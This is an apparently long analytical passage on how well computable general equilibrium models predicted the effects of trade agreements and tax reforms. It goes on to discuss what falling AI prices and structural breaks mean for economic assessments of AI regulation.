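The Michigan team correctly expected the largest change in Mexico, but they predicted less than a tenth of the growth in US trade.

Governments also want to know which industries will grow and which will shrink, so that they can help the workers affected. The models predicted this no better. Another of the three, by Horacio Sobarzo, covered Mexico's trade with the US and Canada. In *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe, 2014), Kehoe, who had worked on this model with Sobarzo, compares its predictions for 21 industries with Mexico's imports from the two countries between 1989 and 2009. The model predicted that imports would fall relative to Mexico's output in nine industries, but in eight of those they rose by about 50 percent or more. Tobacco imports, which it predicted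 would fall 12 percent, rose almost sevenfold.

A correlation measures how closely such predictions match the actual differences between industries. It is 1 if the predicted differences are proportional to the actual ones, 0 if the predictions give no guide to which industries grew more, and negative if industries predicted to grow more tended to grow less. For Sobarzo's model it was −0.12. Kehoe said that the correlations for models from a 1992 conference on NAFTA "average about zero", according to *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, a published summary of Kehoe's talk.

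### Four later agreements

The models of the early 1990s may have been crude, so Kehoe and colleagues tested whether newer ones do better by running the standard GTAP model on four trade agreements that took effect between 2004 and 2008. They started from GTAP's 2004 data and set tariffs between the two partners in each agreement to zero. They then compared the predicted change in each industry's exports with its actual growth between 2002 and 2015, adjusted for growth in the exporter's economy. Tariffs between the partners averaged 5.4 percent in 2002 and 0.2 percent in 2015.

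They compared GTAP with a much simpler rule. For each pair of countries, they ranked all products by the value of trade and marked the smallest ones that together made up a tenth of the total. They predicted that industries would grow faster if these little-traded products made up a larger share of their exports. The rule doesn't use tariffs, production costs or links between industries.

| Exporter → importer | Correlation, GTAP | Correlation, little-traded share |
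|---|---|---|
| US → Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia → US | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| US → Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile → US | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China → Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile → China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China → New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand → China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.49 |

The figures leave out two outliers: American petroleum exports to Chile, which the shale boom drove up, and Australian beef exports to the US. The US had kept a quota on Australian beef, and the value of that trade rose mainly because beef prices did, partly after mad cow disease was found in American cattle. Even without these two cases, the average correlation for GTAP is zero. The simple rule did better in all eight directions of trade, though only narrowly for Chile's exports to China.

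### Why little-traded products grew fastest

Under the Armington assumption, the modeller calculates each preference weight from base-year trade. Suppose buyers face a 10 percent tariff on two products, one with imports of $100 million and the other with $1 million. If the elasticity is 5, removing the tariff increases imports of both by 61 percent, to $161 million and $1.6 million. A product with no imports in the base year has a weight of zero, so the model predicts no imports of it at any price.

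Actual trade grew very differently. Between 1992 and 2006, Mexico's exports of little-traded products to Canada grew by 206 percent more than its output, while its other exports to Canada grew by only 56 percent more. At those rates, an industry that starts with half its exports in little-traded products would see its total exports grow by 131 percent more than output, compared with 59 percent more for an industry that starts with 2 percent. The share of little-traded products in an industry's exports therefore helps to predict which industries' exports will grow most.

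Buyers may import little of a product because of the tariff or the cost of entering the market, but the model assumes they don't much want it. An exporter has to find distributors, meet local standards and advertise before selling anything, and a tariff cut can make that effort worthwhile. The first customers are usually cheaper to win than later ones, so a small exporter can grow quickly. Kehoe's talk covers a related mistake in the models, inferring what a country is good at from what it sells while the barriers are still in place.

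The products involved are numerous and hard to pick individually. In 1989 Canada exported 1,855 products to Mexico, and the 1,326 with the lowest export values made up a tenth of the total. Wrenches, scissors and some nickel articles were all little-traded products in the same industry. Between 1989 and 2009 Mexico's imports of wrenches from the US and Canada fell slightly relative to its output, while its imports of scissors grew by 175 percent and those of the nickel articles by about 1,800 percent.

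Little-traded products help to predict which industries will grow fastest, but established products supplied most of the growth in the dollar value of trade. According to Kehoe's talk, little-traded products accounted for 10 percent of trade growth among the NAFTA countries and 26 percent of the growth in US trade with Chile, China and South Korea.

The rule also makes large errors. It predicted that Mexico's leather imports from its NAFTA partners would grow by 246 percent relative to output, but they grew by 60 percent. Kehoe calls it "atheoretical", and it doesn't estimate prices, wages or jobs. Trade in little-traded products also grows quickly during general economic growth, even without a trade agreement, so some of the rule's success may come from predicting growth that would have happened anyway. Its average of 0.49 shows that the growth of industries was partly predictable from data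 available in advance, but not that the rule measures a policy's effect better than a CGE model does.

### The US–South Korea agreement

In 2007, the US International Trade Commission published its predictions for a free trade agreement with South Korea, which took effect in 2012. Rosnick and Baker (2016), in *Trade and Jobs*, tested those predictions for 38 industries. As a baseline, they projected each industry's trade in 2013–15 from its growth between 2006–08 and 2009–11. They then compared the gap between actual trade and this baseline with the commission's prediction.

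If the predictions had been right on average, each extra percentage point of predicted growth would have gone with one extra point of actual growth. Rosnick and Baker found that it went with 7.1 points less growth for exports and 1.0 point less for imports, though the margins of error were too wide to reliably distinguish either figure from zero. They conclude that the model was of no use in identifying winners and losers.

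Rosnick and Baker's own results for imports are less clear-cut. They discuss only the −1.0 in their text, but a version of the calculation that gives less influence to extreme industries produced 0.7, which does differ reliably from zero. The same method gave almost exactly zero for exports, so the evidence against the export predictions is stronger.

The baseline is also weak. Each industry's trend comes from years that include the worst recession since the 1930s, and Dixon and Rimmer had found that past growth in a commodity's trade explains almost none of its later growth. The commission had predicted changes of 0.3 percent or less for sugar exports and coal imports, while actual coal imports fell to a tenth of their earlier level. Nobody could detect an effect of 0.3 percent amid changes that large, even if the prediction was right.

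Evaluators have also disagreed about how well models predicted the effects of the older agreement between the US and Canada. Kehoe's slides list it as a success for a forerunner of the Michigan model, based on a 1999 evaluation by Alan Fox. Rosnick and Baker cite a 1991 paper by Ricardo Grinspun, which found virtually no correlation between different models' lists of winners and losers, and only weak correlations between those lists and actual output. Grinspun had at most three years of data.

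### Spain's tax reform

CGE models have done better on taxes. When Spain joined the European Community in 1986, it replaced a range of indirect taxes, including one on every stage of production, with a value-added tax. A team including Kehoe had built a model to predict the effects. *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model* (Kehoe, Polo and Sancho, 1994) compared the model's results with what happened and found that it performed well, particularly with the other shocks of 1986 included. The main results also held under different closures.

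Kehoe's slides show how much depended on those other shocks.

| Correlation with the actual change, 1985–86 | Tax reform only | Other shocks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices in nine categories | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Five items of public finance | 0.99 | −0.70 | 0.92 |

With only the tax reform included, the model failed to predict which prices would rise fastest. It predicted that transport prices would rise by 2.6 percent, but they fell by 4 percent in a year when the world oil price collapsed. In 1987, a minister judging the model by consumer prices would probably have called it a failure. Once the modellers included the other shocks, adding the reform improved the model's match with the data from 0.87 to 0.94.

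The model predicted public finances accurately without such help. It predicted that indirect taxes would rise by 3.3 percent of output, and they rose by 2.4 percent. It also got the direction of change right for four of the five items. This was easier than predicting trade by industry because the modellers knew the new tax rates, and revenue depends mostly on those rates and on spending, which changes little in a single year.

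### How much of the growth in trade was NAFTA's doing?

The Spanish case supports the main objection to Kehoe's verdict on the NAFTA models. Dixon and Rimmer argue in *Identifying the Effects of NAFTA on the U.S. Economy* that the modellers were estimating the effect of NAFTA alone, not forecasting trade in 2000 or 2005. Kehoe's evidence is total growth in trade, which also includes the effects of technology, employment growth and changes elsewhere in the world.

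To separate these causes, Dixon and Rimmer used their model of the US economy for 1992 to 1998. They treated any change in trade with Canada and Mexico beyond the change in trade with the rest of the world as an effect of NAFTA. For example, the US tariff on Canadian ice cream fell by 15.3 percentage points, from 27.4 to 12.1 percent, while tariffs on ice cream from other countries fell by 1.1 points. They attributed only the remaining 14.2 points to NAFTA.

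US imports from Mexico grew by 241 percent over these six years. Dixon and Rimmer attribute 144 percentage points of this to NAFTA and 97 to everything else, so comparing the old models' predictions with total growth makes the models look worse than they were. They also find that trade with Canada grew mainly for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

Yet American tariff cuts on Mexican goods account for only 12 of the 144 points. Almost all the rest comes from a fall of about 7.5 percent in the price of Mexican goods before tariffs, relative to goods from other countries. Dixon and Rimmer had expected such a fall, because access to a larger market lets Mexican firms produce more cheaply. A modeller in 1992 who entered only the tariff cuts would have missed the fall. Part of the fall may have nothing to do with NAFTA. The Mexican peso lost about half its value within months of December 1994,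 which made Mexican goods cheaper in dollars. The method would count this as a NAFTA effect. Dixon and Rimmer acknowledge that their NAFTA factors include other causes.

Their objection also means that GTAP's average correlation of zero could come from either a bad model or a small tariff effect. Tariffs of about 5 percent have a small effect next to 13 years of growth in China or Chile, so even a model that estimated that effect perfectly might show little correlation with total growth. Either way, GTAP's figures gave governments little guide to which industries would expand.

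### Newer models and better data

Shikher, an economist at the trade commission, tested whether a different kind of model, developed by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, would have predicted NAFTA's effects better. Each industry in the model contains many goods, and countries differ in how efficiently they make each one. Buyers get each good from the country that can deliver it at the lowest price, including transport and tariffs. They buy mostly domestic goods because foreign ones cost more to deliver, not because of a fixed preference, so lower barriers can shift all purchases of a good to a new supplier.

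Using data for 1989, Shikher's model predicted that Mexican exports would grow by 130 percent relative to output, and they grew by 120 percent. It predicted 24 percent for US exports, which grew by 39 percent. Across industries, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in import shares was 0.95 for Shikher's model and 0.31 for the Michigan model. Both correlations exclude trade between Canada and Mexico, about 1 percent of NAFTA trade, which Shikher's model predicted badly.

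Shikher then changed the model piece by piece to find out why it did better. Lowering the elasticity from about 8 to 3, close to the Michigan model's, cut the average predicted change in import shares from 43 to 10 percent, while the actual average was 36 percent. The correlation only fell to 0.87, so the elasticity affected the size of the predicted changes much more than their pattern. When Shikher also used the Michigan team's data on trade barriers, the correlation dropped to 0.74, mostly because of non-tariff barriers such as quotas and licences, which are hard to express as a percentage of the price.

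In a preliminary draft, *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models*, Fox, Shikher and Tsigas (2015) ran the GTAP model on NAFTA in the same way. With its standard elasticities, GTAP underestimated the growth of the three countries' total trade, though by less than the Michigan model had. With every elasticity set to 8, its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with changes in import shares. Because GTAP uses the Armington assumption, that assumption can't explain all of the Michigan model's failure. Better data on barriers and higher elasticities probably account for much of the improvement.

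These were not true forecasts, however. Both tests used estimates of non-tariff barriers for 1999–2001, the earliest in the database they used but several years after NAFTA began. Fox and colleagues argue that this makes the predicted growth too small, since NAFTA had already lowered some of the barriers by then. The economists also chose elasticities of about 8 long after the early forecasts had proved too low.

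Kehoe and colleagues found that another model of the Eaton–Kortum type, by Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro, performed less well. Its predictions had an average correlation of −0.01 with trade growth under NAFTA, against 0.33 for the little-traded rule. Correlations for individual country pairs ranged from 0.54 for US exports to Mexico to −0.68 for Mexican exports to Canada. Without trade between Canada and Mexico, the model's average rises to 0.27, slightly above the rule's 0.24. Shikher's results are still much better on the remaining four directions of trade, perhaps because Shikher included non-tariff barriers and used only eight broad industries, while Caliendo and Parro changed only tariffs and used 20 industries.

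Kehoe and colleagues also ran a version of the Caliendo–Parro model without the purchases that industries make from one another, and its predictions were no worse. This is awkward for CGE modellers, because a main reason for using such models is that they can trace effects from one industry to its suppliers and customers.

### Where displaced workers go

Trade models are also weak at answering questions about jobs. The standard GTAP model has a closure that fixes total employment, so a worker who leaves a textile factory immediately starts work elsewhere. Dixon and Rimmer make the same assumption for the six years of their NAFTA study. They reason that population and the business cycle determine how many people work, so over several years trade changes wages rather than total employment.

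This is defensible as a statement about a whole country over a long period. US employment has grown with the population through many changes in trade policy. Rosnick and Baker object that recessions can last for years and that a larger trade deficit can reduce demand for domestic work. The US deficit with South Korea grew from $13.2 billion in 2011 to $28.3 billion in 2015, though they concede that the agreement may not have caused the increase.

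The employment assumption can reverse a result. For the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a proposed 12-country trade agreement, Peter Petri and Michael Plummer used a CGE model with near-full employment and projected that US output would be 0.5 percent higher in 2030. Jeronim Capaldo and Alex Izurieta used a model in which the agreement could reduce employment, and projected 448,000 fewer US jobs and 0.54 percent less output by 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Free Trade Agreement and Potential Employment Effects* likewise found that models gave "widely disparate estimates" of the jobs affected, depending on their assumptions.

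The best-known evidence on what happens to displaced workers comes from American areas that competed with imports from China. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared 722 local labour markets on the US mainland, some of which had specialised in goods that China began to export in large quantities, such as furniture and toys. To avoid confusing Chinese competition with changes in American demand, the paper based its estimates on the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. Between 1990 and 2007, the more exposed areas had higher unemployment, more people outside the labour force and lower wages. The imports accounted for about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment.

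Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, put total job losses from Chinese import competition between 1999 and 2011 at 2.0 to 2.4 million, including jobs at suppliers. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, found that exposed areas still had lower employment rates in 2019, although the growth in import competition had levelled off around 2010. Other work had replaced few of the lost factory jobs. A fall in the overall employment rate absorbed 86 percent of the loss of manufacturing jobs, a share that would be zero under full employment.

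Other economists dispute the size of the national loss. The method compares areas, so it can't detect gains that all areas share, such as cheaper parts for firms. *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2018) included the benefits to firms that buy Chinese inputs and found that trade with China raised local employment overall, mostly outside manufacturing. *US Exports and Employment* (Feenstra, Ma and Xu, 2019) found that growth in American exports largely offset the job losses from Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007.

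These objections are more about the total number of jobs than about what happened to the people who lost them. *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, used records that follow individual workers. Total employment in the exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, but the new jobs went mainly to young adults and immigrants in services such as health care, retail and hospitality. Former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs and did not fully recover their lost earnings. A CGE model that assumes full employment could therefore predict the number of jobs in such an area in 2019 quite well and still be wrong about what happened to the people who worked there in 2000.

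Models can include the costs workers face when they change industry or state. *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) does this, and estimates that Chinese competition eliminated about 550,000 US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 16 percent of the decline, while the country as a whole gained. The model needs data on how often people move between industries and places, which may not be available for an assessment of a state law.

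### From tariffs to AI rules

A tariff is the easiest policy to enter into a CGE model, because the law sets the percentage. The NAFTA tests suggest that errors grow when modellers have to convert other policies, such as licences or quotas, into a percentage of the price. AI rules always need this conversion. For a duty to review automated decisions, the percentage depends on estimates of the number of firms covered, the hours spent on review and the reviewers' wages, and there is no official rate to check it against.

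AI rules are also small compared with trade agreements. The $3.5 billion first-year cost of California's privacy package is less than a tenth of one percent of the state's output. If tariff cuts of 5 percent left no clear pattern across industries, a cost this small is unlikely to leave one either. An evaluator could look for effects within covered firms, as the studies of European data protection law did, but comparing whole industries would probably show no clear pattern, whether or not the model was good.

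An AI rule's estimated total cost may be more reliable than a ranking of the industries it affects. The Spanish model predicted tax revenue well, and in the made-up economy the total burden barely changed with the elasticity. Models have the weakest record on detailed results, such as the job effects by industry that California's finance department requested. An assessment can still publish these results, but a legislator would be unwise to choose between two versions of a rule because a model predicts 2,000 fewer lost jobs in finance under one of them.

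Small software services closely parallel the little-traded products. A service that is tiny in the base year gets a tiny preference weight, so the model shows almost no loss from a rule that stops it from growing. The number of new apps halved after the European data protection law, the kind of effect a calibrated model would miss. Analysts could check what share of each covered industry's revenue comes from products launched in the past few years and treat the estimate with more caution where that share is high. The trade results suggest this check but not how much to adjust the estimate.

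The evidence on workers may apply only partly to AI. The Chinese import shock did the most damage in specialised areas with few graduates, whereas much of the office work that AI can do is in large cities with many employers, which could make it easier for workers to move. But the import shock mostly affected manufacturing, so displaced workers could look for work in services. AI could affect many service occupations at the same time.

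The full-employment assumption also affects the comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a rule requiring human review keeps 1,000 clerks in their jobs for an extra year. A model that assumes full employment counts this as a cost, because the clerks could have produced something else. If a third of them would instead have spent that year out of work, and each produces $50,000 of output a year, the rule has preserved about $17 million of output that the model leaves out. The model can also understate the cost of a firm closing because of the rule, since it assumes the staff find new jobs at once, when they may lose income for years.

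## What a technological jump does to a calibrated model

The trade agreements that economists used to test CGE models mostly removed tariffs of a few percent. The price of AI can change far more in a single year, and a jump that large can break a calibrated model in four ways. Buyers may become more willing to switch to the new technology, which changes an elasticity. Firms may start selling a product that didn't exist in the base year. Steady growth may end, and the division of income between workers and the owners of capital may stop being stable. A new rule may change how firms behave, making their past reactions a poor guide to their future ones.

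### When the price of AI falls 13-fold

Many CGE models use the same equation for the goods that households buy and for the inputs that firms use:

spending share = weight × p^(1−σ) / (sum of weight × p^(1−σ) over all goods)

Here p is the good's price relative to the base year and σ is the elasticity of substitution. In the base year every price is 1, so the weights add up to 1 and each good's share equals its weight.

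Suppose firms spend 1 percent of their costs on AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. If the price of AI falls that much while all other prices stay the same, p is 1/13. With an elasticity of 2, p^(1−σ) is 13, and

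AI share = (0.01 × 13) / (0.01 × 13 + 0.99) = 0.13 / 1.12 = 11.6 percent

With an elasticity of 0.5, p^(1−σ) is the square root of 1/13, or 0.277. The AI share is then 0.0028 / 0.9928, or 0.3 percent.

| Share in base year | Elasticity | Share after the price fall | Cost of producing the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 11.6% | −10.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% | −2.5% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.3% | −1.4% |
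| 0% | any | 0% | no change |

Firms buy more AI in each of the first three rows. If their total spending stays the same, they buy about 150 times as much at an elasticity of 2 and less than four times as much at 0.5.

These differences also affect the estimated cost of a rule. Suppose a rule raises the price of AI by 10 percent. With base-year data, the estimated increase in firms' total costs is about 0.1 percent, whichever elasticity the model uses. After the 13-fold price fall, the same rule raises total costs by 1.1 percent at an elasticity of 2 and by 0.03 percent at 0.5, so the first estimate is about 40 times the second.

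The elasticity also can't stay at 2 for long if the price of AI keeps falling at this pace. A second 13-fold fall would bring the AI share to 63 percent, and a third would bring it to 96 percent. Firms are unlikely to spend almost everything on AI within three years. Either the elasticity will drop once AI has taken over the work that suits it, or the price firms pay falls more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score.

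### Which price to enter

There is some evidence that the price falls more slowly. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also find that the cost of a given benchmark score is falling at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year for a given level of performance.

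In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched 21,024 posted prices with an estimate of each model's capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token (a short piece of text) fell by about 40 percent a year at constant capability, though the range of uncertainty is wide, from about 10 to 60 percent. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell.

Zhu also calculated a matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, and found that it fell by only 7 percent a year. Developers rarely cut the price of a model that is already on sale. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price, and the index leaves out the improvement. This matters for official statistics because, as Zhu notes, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index.

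| Yearly fall in the price of AI | AI share, elasticity 2 | AI share, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 11.6% | 0.3% |
| 5- to 10-fold | 4.8–9.2% | 0.3–0.4% |
| 40 percent | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 7 percent | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Roodman and Bye's figure is the better guide for a buyer who switches to the cheapest adequate model as soon as it appears, and Zhu's is closer to what a buyer who stays with the better-known models would see. With the matched-model index, the choice of elasticity hardly matters, because the economic model registers almost no change in price.

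### A changed elasticity

A model fits its base-year data with any elasticity, as the made-up economy showed, so an elasticity can change unnoticed until prices move.

Recalibrating the model to a newer base year corrects the weight on AI but not an error in the elasticity. Suppose better AI has raised the true elasticity from 0.5 to 2, but the modeller still uses 0.5. After the first 13-fold price fall, the model predicts an AI share of 0.3 percent, while the actual share is 11.6 percent. The modeller then sets the weight to 11.6 percent and all prices back to 1, and the model fits the data perfectly again. If the price falls another 13-fold, the model predicts that the share will drop to 3.5 percent, but it actually rises to 63 percent.

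### A product missing from the base year

As in the trade models, a product with no sales in the base year has a weight of zero, so its share stays at zero whatever happens to its price.

A modeller can give the new product a small positive weight, but its resulting share is then almost proportional to that guess. With an elasticity of 2 and a 13-fold price fall, a weight of 0.01 percent gives a share of 0.13 percent, and a weight of 0.1 percent gives a share of 1.3 percent.

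Base-year data can't supply the weight, even in principle. When σ is above 1, p^(1−σ) approaches zero as the price rises without limit. A product that nobody could make at any price therefore has a share of zero, just like a product that nobody wanted, even though only the first could sell well once somebody invents a way to make it.

A model that omits a new product can also miss the largest cost of a rule. In this type of model, a new product that takes a share s of spending lowers the cost of living to (1 − s)^(1/(σ−1)) of its earlier level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between products. If the product takes 5 percent of spending, buyers save 5 percent at an elasticity of 2 and about 1.3 percent at an elasticity of 5, where existing products are close substitutes. Buyers would lose that saving if a rule kept the product off the market, but a model without the product would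 put the loss at zero.

### The end of steady growth

The share equation also applies to capital and labour, with the cost of capital and wages as the prices. On a balanced growth path, capital grows at the same rate as effective labour (hours worked multiplied by productivity). Neither becomes scarcer relative to the other, so both prices stay at 1 and income shares stay at their base-year values for any elasticity. Such a baseline will look reasonable even if the elasticity between capital and labour is badly wrong.

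Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income, and AI then halves the cost of capital relative to the cost of effective labour. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.5, the workers' share falls to 51 percent. If it is 0.5, their share rises to 68 percent, because firms still need people for the work that the cheaper machines can't do. If the government takes 30 percent of wages and 15 percent of income from capital, its revenue falls from 24 to 22.7 percent of income in the first case. An assessment that used the old shares to predict a rule's effect on tax revenue would start from the wrong base.

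The rate of growth may change as well. If AI adds one percentage point a year to growth and a rule delays the start by a year, output will be about 1 percent lower in each later year than without the rule. A model that treats productivity growth as a fixed input, as the Californian model does, omits this loss. Task-based models, in which machines can take over work from people, allow both income shares and growth to change.

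### Rules that change behaviour

The first three breaks can happen whether or not the government adopts a rule. Robert Lucas's critique of 1976 concerns changes that the policy itself causes. Lucas considered models of the form

next year's outcome = F(this year's outcome, policy, θ)

where θ stands for the parameters that economists estimate from past data. People form expectations partly from how the government usually behaves, so θ depends on the policy in force when economists collected the data. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for investment. Firms' response to a credit depends on how long they expect it to last, so their response to earlier credits may not predict their response to a permanent one.

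The same problem can arise with a rule that makes an AI service more expensive. Suppose that firms' purchases of the service fall by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in today's price, and by another 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price they expect next year. In the past, only a fifth of each price rise remained a year later, as firms expected. An economist who compares past prices and purchases will measure a response of 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4 percent, and will predict that a 10 percent price rise cuts purchases by 14 percent. If the rule is permanent, firms expect the whole increase to last, and their purchases fall by 30 percent.

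Some reactions to a policy have no precedent. For example, no firm has a reason to stay just below a revenue threshold before a law sets one, so past data can't show how many firms will do so. The baseline may then be accurate, with all the error in the policy deviation.

### Two past jumps: solar power and shale oil

For years, forecasters underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Many climate-policy scenarios come from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections, by nine teams using these models, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year, and all were below 6 percent. The actual fall was 15 percent a year.

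If the cost of solar systems falls 2.6 percent a year, they will be 23 percent cheaper after ten years. At 6 percent a year they will be 46 percent cheaper, and at 15 percent they will be 80 percent cheaper.

Forecasts of global solar capacity were also far too low. In 2010 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected 180 gigawatts for 2024. The world reached that level in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth*. PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows* puts capacity at the end of 2024 at about 2,200 gigawatts, or 12 times the projection.

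Way and colleagues blame limits that modellers built in. Many models had a floor below which the cost of solar power could not fall, and a maximum rate at which countries could build it. Modellers added these limits because, without them, a model given future costs may build solar power faster than anyone plausibly could. But actual costs repeatedly fell below the floors.

Solar power is a doubtful example of a sudden break, because its costs had been falling by roughly 10 percent a year for decades before 2010. The models failed partly because they assumed that this decline would soon stop. Some models are still out of date. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that several scenarios have less solar capacity in 2040 than is already operating today, and that 85 percent of scenarios have higher solar costs than the paper's median forecast. It suggests that old input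 data probably explain more of the gap than the way the models work.

Shale oil was closer to a real jump. Hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil and gas from rock by injecting fluid at high pressure, greatly increased American oil production. Petroleum grew from 1.9 percent of US exports to Chile in 2002 to 33.6 percent in 2015. Kehoe and colleagues therefore left petroleum out of their GTAP test. They also dropped every industry with no trade in either 2002 or 2015, which excludes newly traded products.

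This change was far outside the model's range. US petroleum exports to Chile grew 26-fold relative to all other US exports there. With fixed weights, the share equation would require petroleum's relative price to fall by 96 percent at an elasticity of 2, or by 56 percent at an elasticity of 5. Oil cost more in 2015 than in 2002, so the equation can fit only if petroleum's weight is much larger.

Dropping petroleum was reasonable for testing whether the model can predict the effects of tariffs. But a test without the outliers only shows how the model performs when technology is fairly stable. A Chilean or American official who used the model in 2002 to predict which industries would grow would have missed the largest change.

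### Why break tests come too late

Economists have statistical tests for structural breaks, but the tests need data from after the break. A CGE model fits its single base year exactly, so it has no errors to test for a break. The tests do apply to the statistical studies that supply the model's elasticities, and to macroeconometric models.

Gregory Chow published the best-known test in 1960. An economist who suspects a break at a certain date fits one equation to the whole period, then separate equations to the years before and after. If the separate equations fit much better, the relationship has probably changed. Suppose an equation has two coefficients and the data cover 40 quarters. The squared errors add up to 100 with one equation and to 80 with two. The test statistic is

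((100 − 80) / 2) / (80 / (40 − 4)) = 4.5

This is above 3.3, which chance alone would exceed only 5 percent of the time, so the economist concludes that the relationship changed.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method in the 1990s for finding several breaks at unknown dates. Economists who use it often require each stretch between breaks to contain at least 15 percent of the data, which is six years in a 40-year quarterly series. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so under this rule economists could not detect a break that began then until about the end of 2028. They can allow shorter stretches, but estimates from a few quarters are imprecise.

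Since the 1990s, Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied the related question of why forecasts fail. With Jennifer Castle, they summarise this work in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016). They find that the most harmful break is a location shift, a change in the average level of the variable being forecast. Other parameter changes make forecasts less precise but don't make them consistently too high or too low.

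If an industry's annual growth rises from 3 percent to 10 percent and stays there, a model that forecasts a return to 3 percent will be 7 percentage points too low every year until someone changes it. Castle and colleagues show that this happens even if the model was exactly right before the break, because its forecasts keep returning to the old equilibrium. A CGE baseline on a balanced growth path has the same weakness.

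One remedy is to add last year's error to this year's forecast. In the example, the forecast is still 7 points too low in the first year but is right on average from the second year on. The correction makes forecasts less precise in ordinary years, because it copies last year's random error into the new forecast. If random errors are typically 2 points, the forecast's typical error grows to about 2.8.

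The IEA's solar forecasts show the limits of updating a model's baseline. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest data, but kept wrongly projecting that yearly installations would stay constant. An assessor who updates the size of the AI industry in this way will have a better baseline, but not a better estimate of how buyers will react when a rule raises the price.

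### What American data show in 2026

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly as of June 2026. Investment in data centres has risen sharply, and so have the prices of some inputs, such as memory chips. Use of AI is growing fast, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. The effects on employment are small and mixed. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think most of the rise began before generative AI spread.

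Young workers are a partial exception. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), cites a 2025 study of US payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13 percent relative decline in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same jobs kept rising. Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

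A July staff note from the Federal Reserve (2026) finds that financial markets react strongly to news about AI, while output and employment show limited signs of a broad transformation. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had held a similar view, that the gains found in studies of individual firms and tasks were not yet visible in national figures, but changed it in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data.

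Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's macroeconometric model, to estimate the effect of the investment boom. Building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. With the rise in share prices included, output was about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. The simulation leaves out productivity gains, which Furman believes are small so far, so it treats AI as an ordinary shock and can't show whether the economy's parameters are changing.

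Weak national data are also to be expected in the early years of a large change. Brault and colleagues note that electricity did not transform productivity in American factories until the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power station opened. Computing took about a decade to appear in industry statistics. Firms first have to reorganise work and train staff, and their measured productivity may fall while they do. Brault and colleagues add that AI could spread faster than these technologies because firms can get it over the internet.

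Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the products now include AI features. A statistical agency that doesn't adjust for the better quality will record the increase as inflation. A CGE model that uses the official price would then predict that firms switch away from software, even though they may be getting more for their money. The 2026 figures could reflect either no structural break or the start of a large one, so they are a weak reason to keep old parameters in an assessment of the next ten years.

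### Parameters that may outlast a break

CGE modellers answer the Lucas critique by arguing that people's choices follow the same logic under any policy. This argument works much better for a new tax than for AI, because a technological jump changes the technology itself.

The reply is more convincing where a relationship has already held through large changes. Way and colleagues use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Solar production grew by 44 percent a year for 30 years, doubling about every 1.9 years, while costs fell by about 10 percent a year, or roughly 18 percent per doubling. A forecast made in 2010 with this method predicted the 2020 cost of solar power far better than any of the official or academic models. In tests on 50 technologies, about 6,000 forecasts that used only data available at the time had errors of about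 the expected size up to 20 years ahead.

The law would not have helped for every technology. The inflation-adjusted costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant, and the cost of nuclear power has risen, so an analyst must first decide whether a technology belongs to the small group that keeps getting cheaper. For AI, detailed price records start only in 2023.

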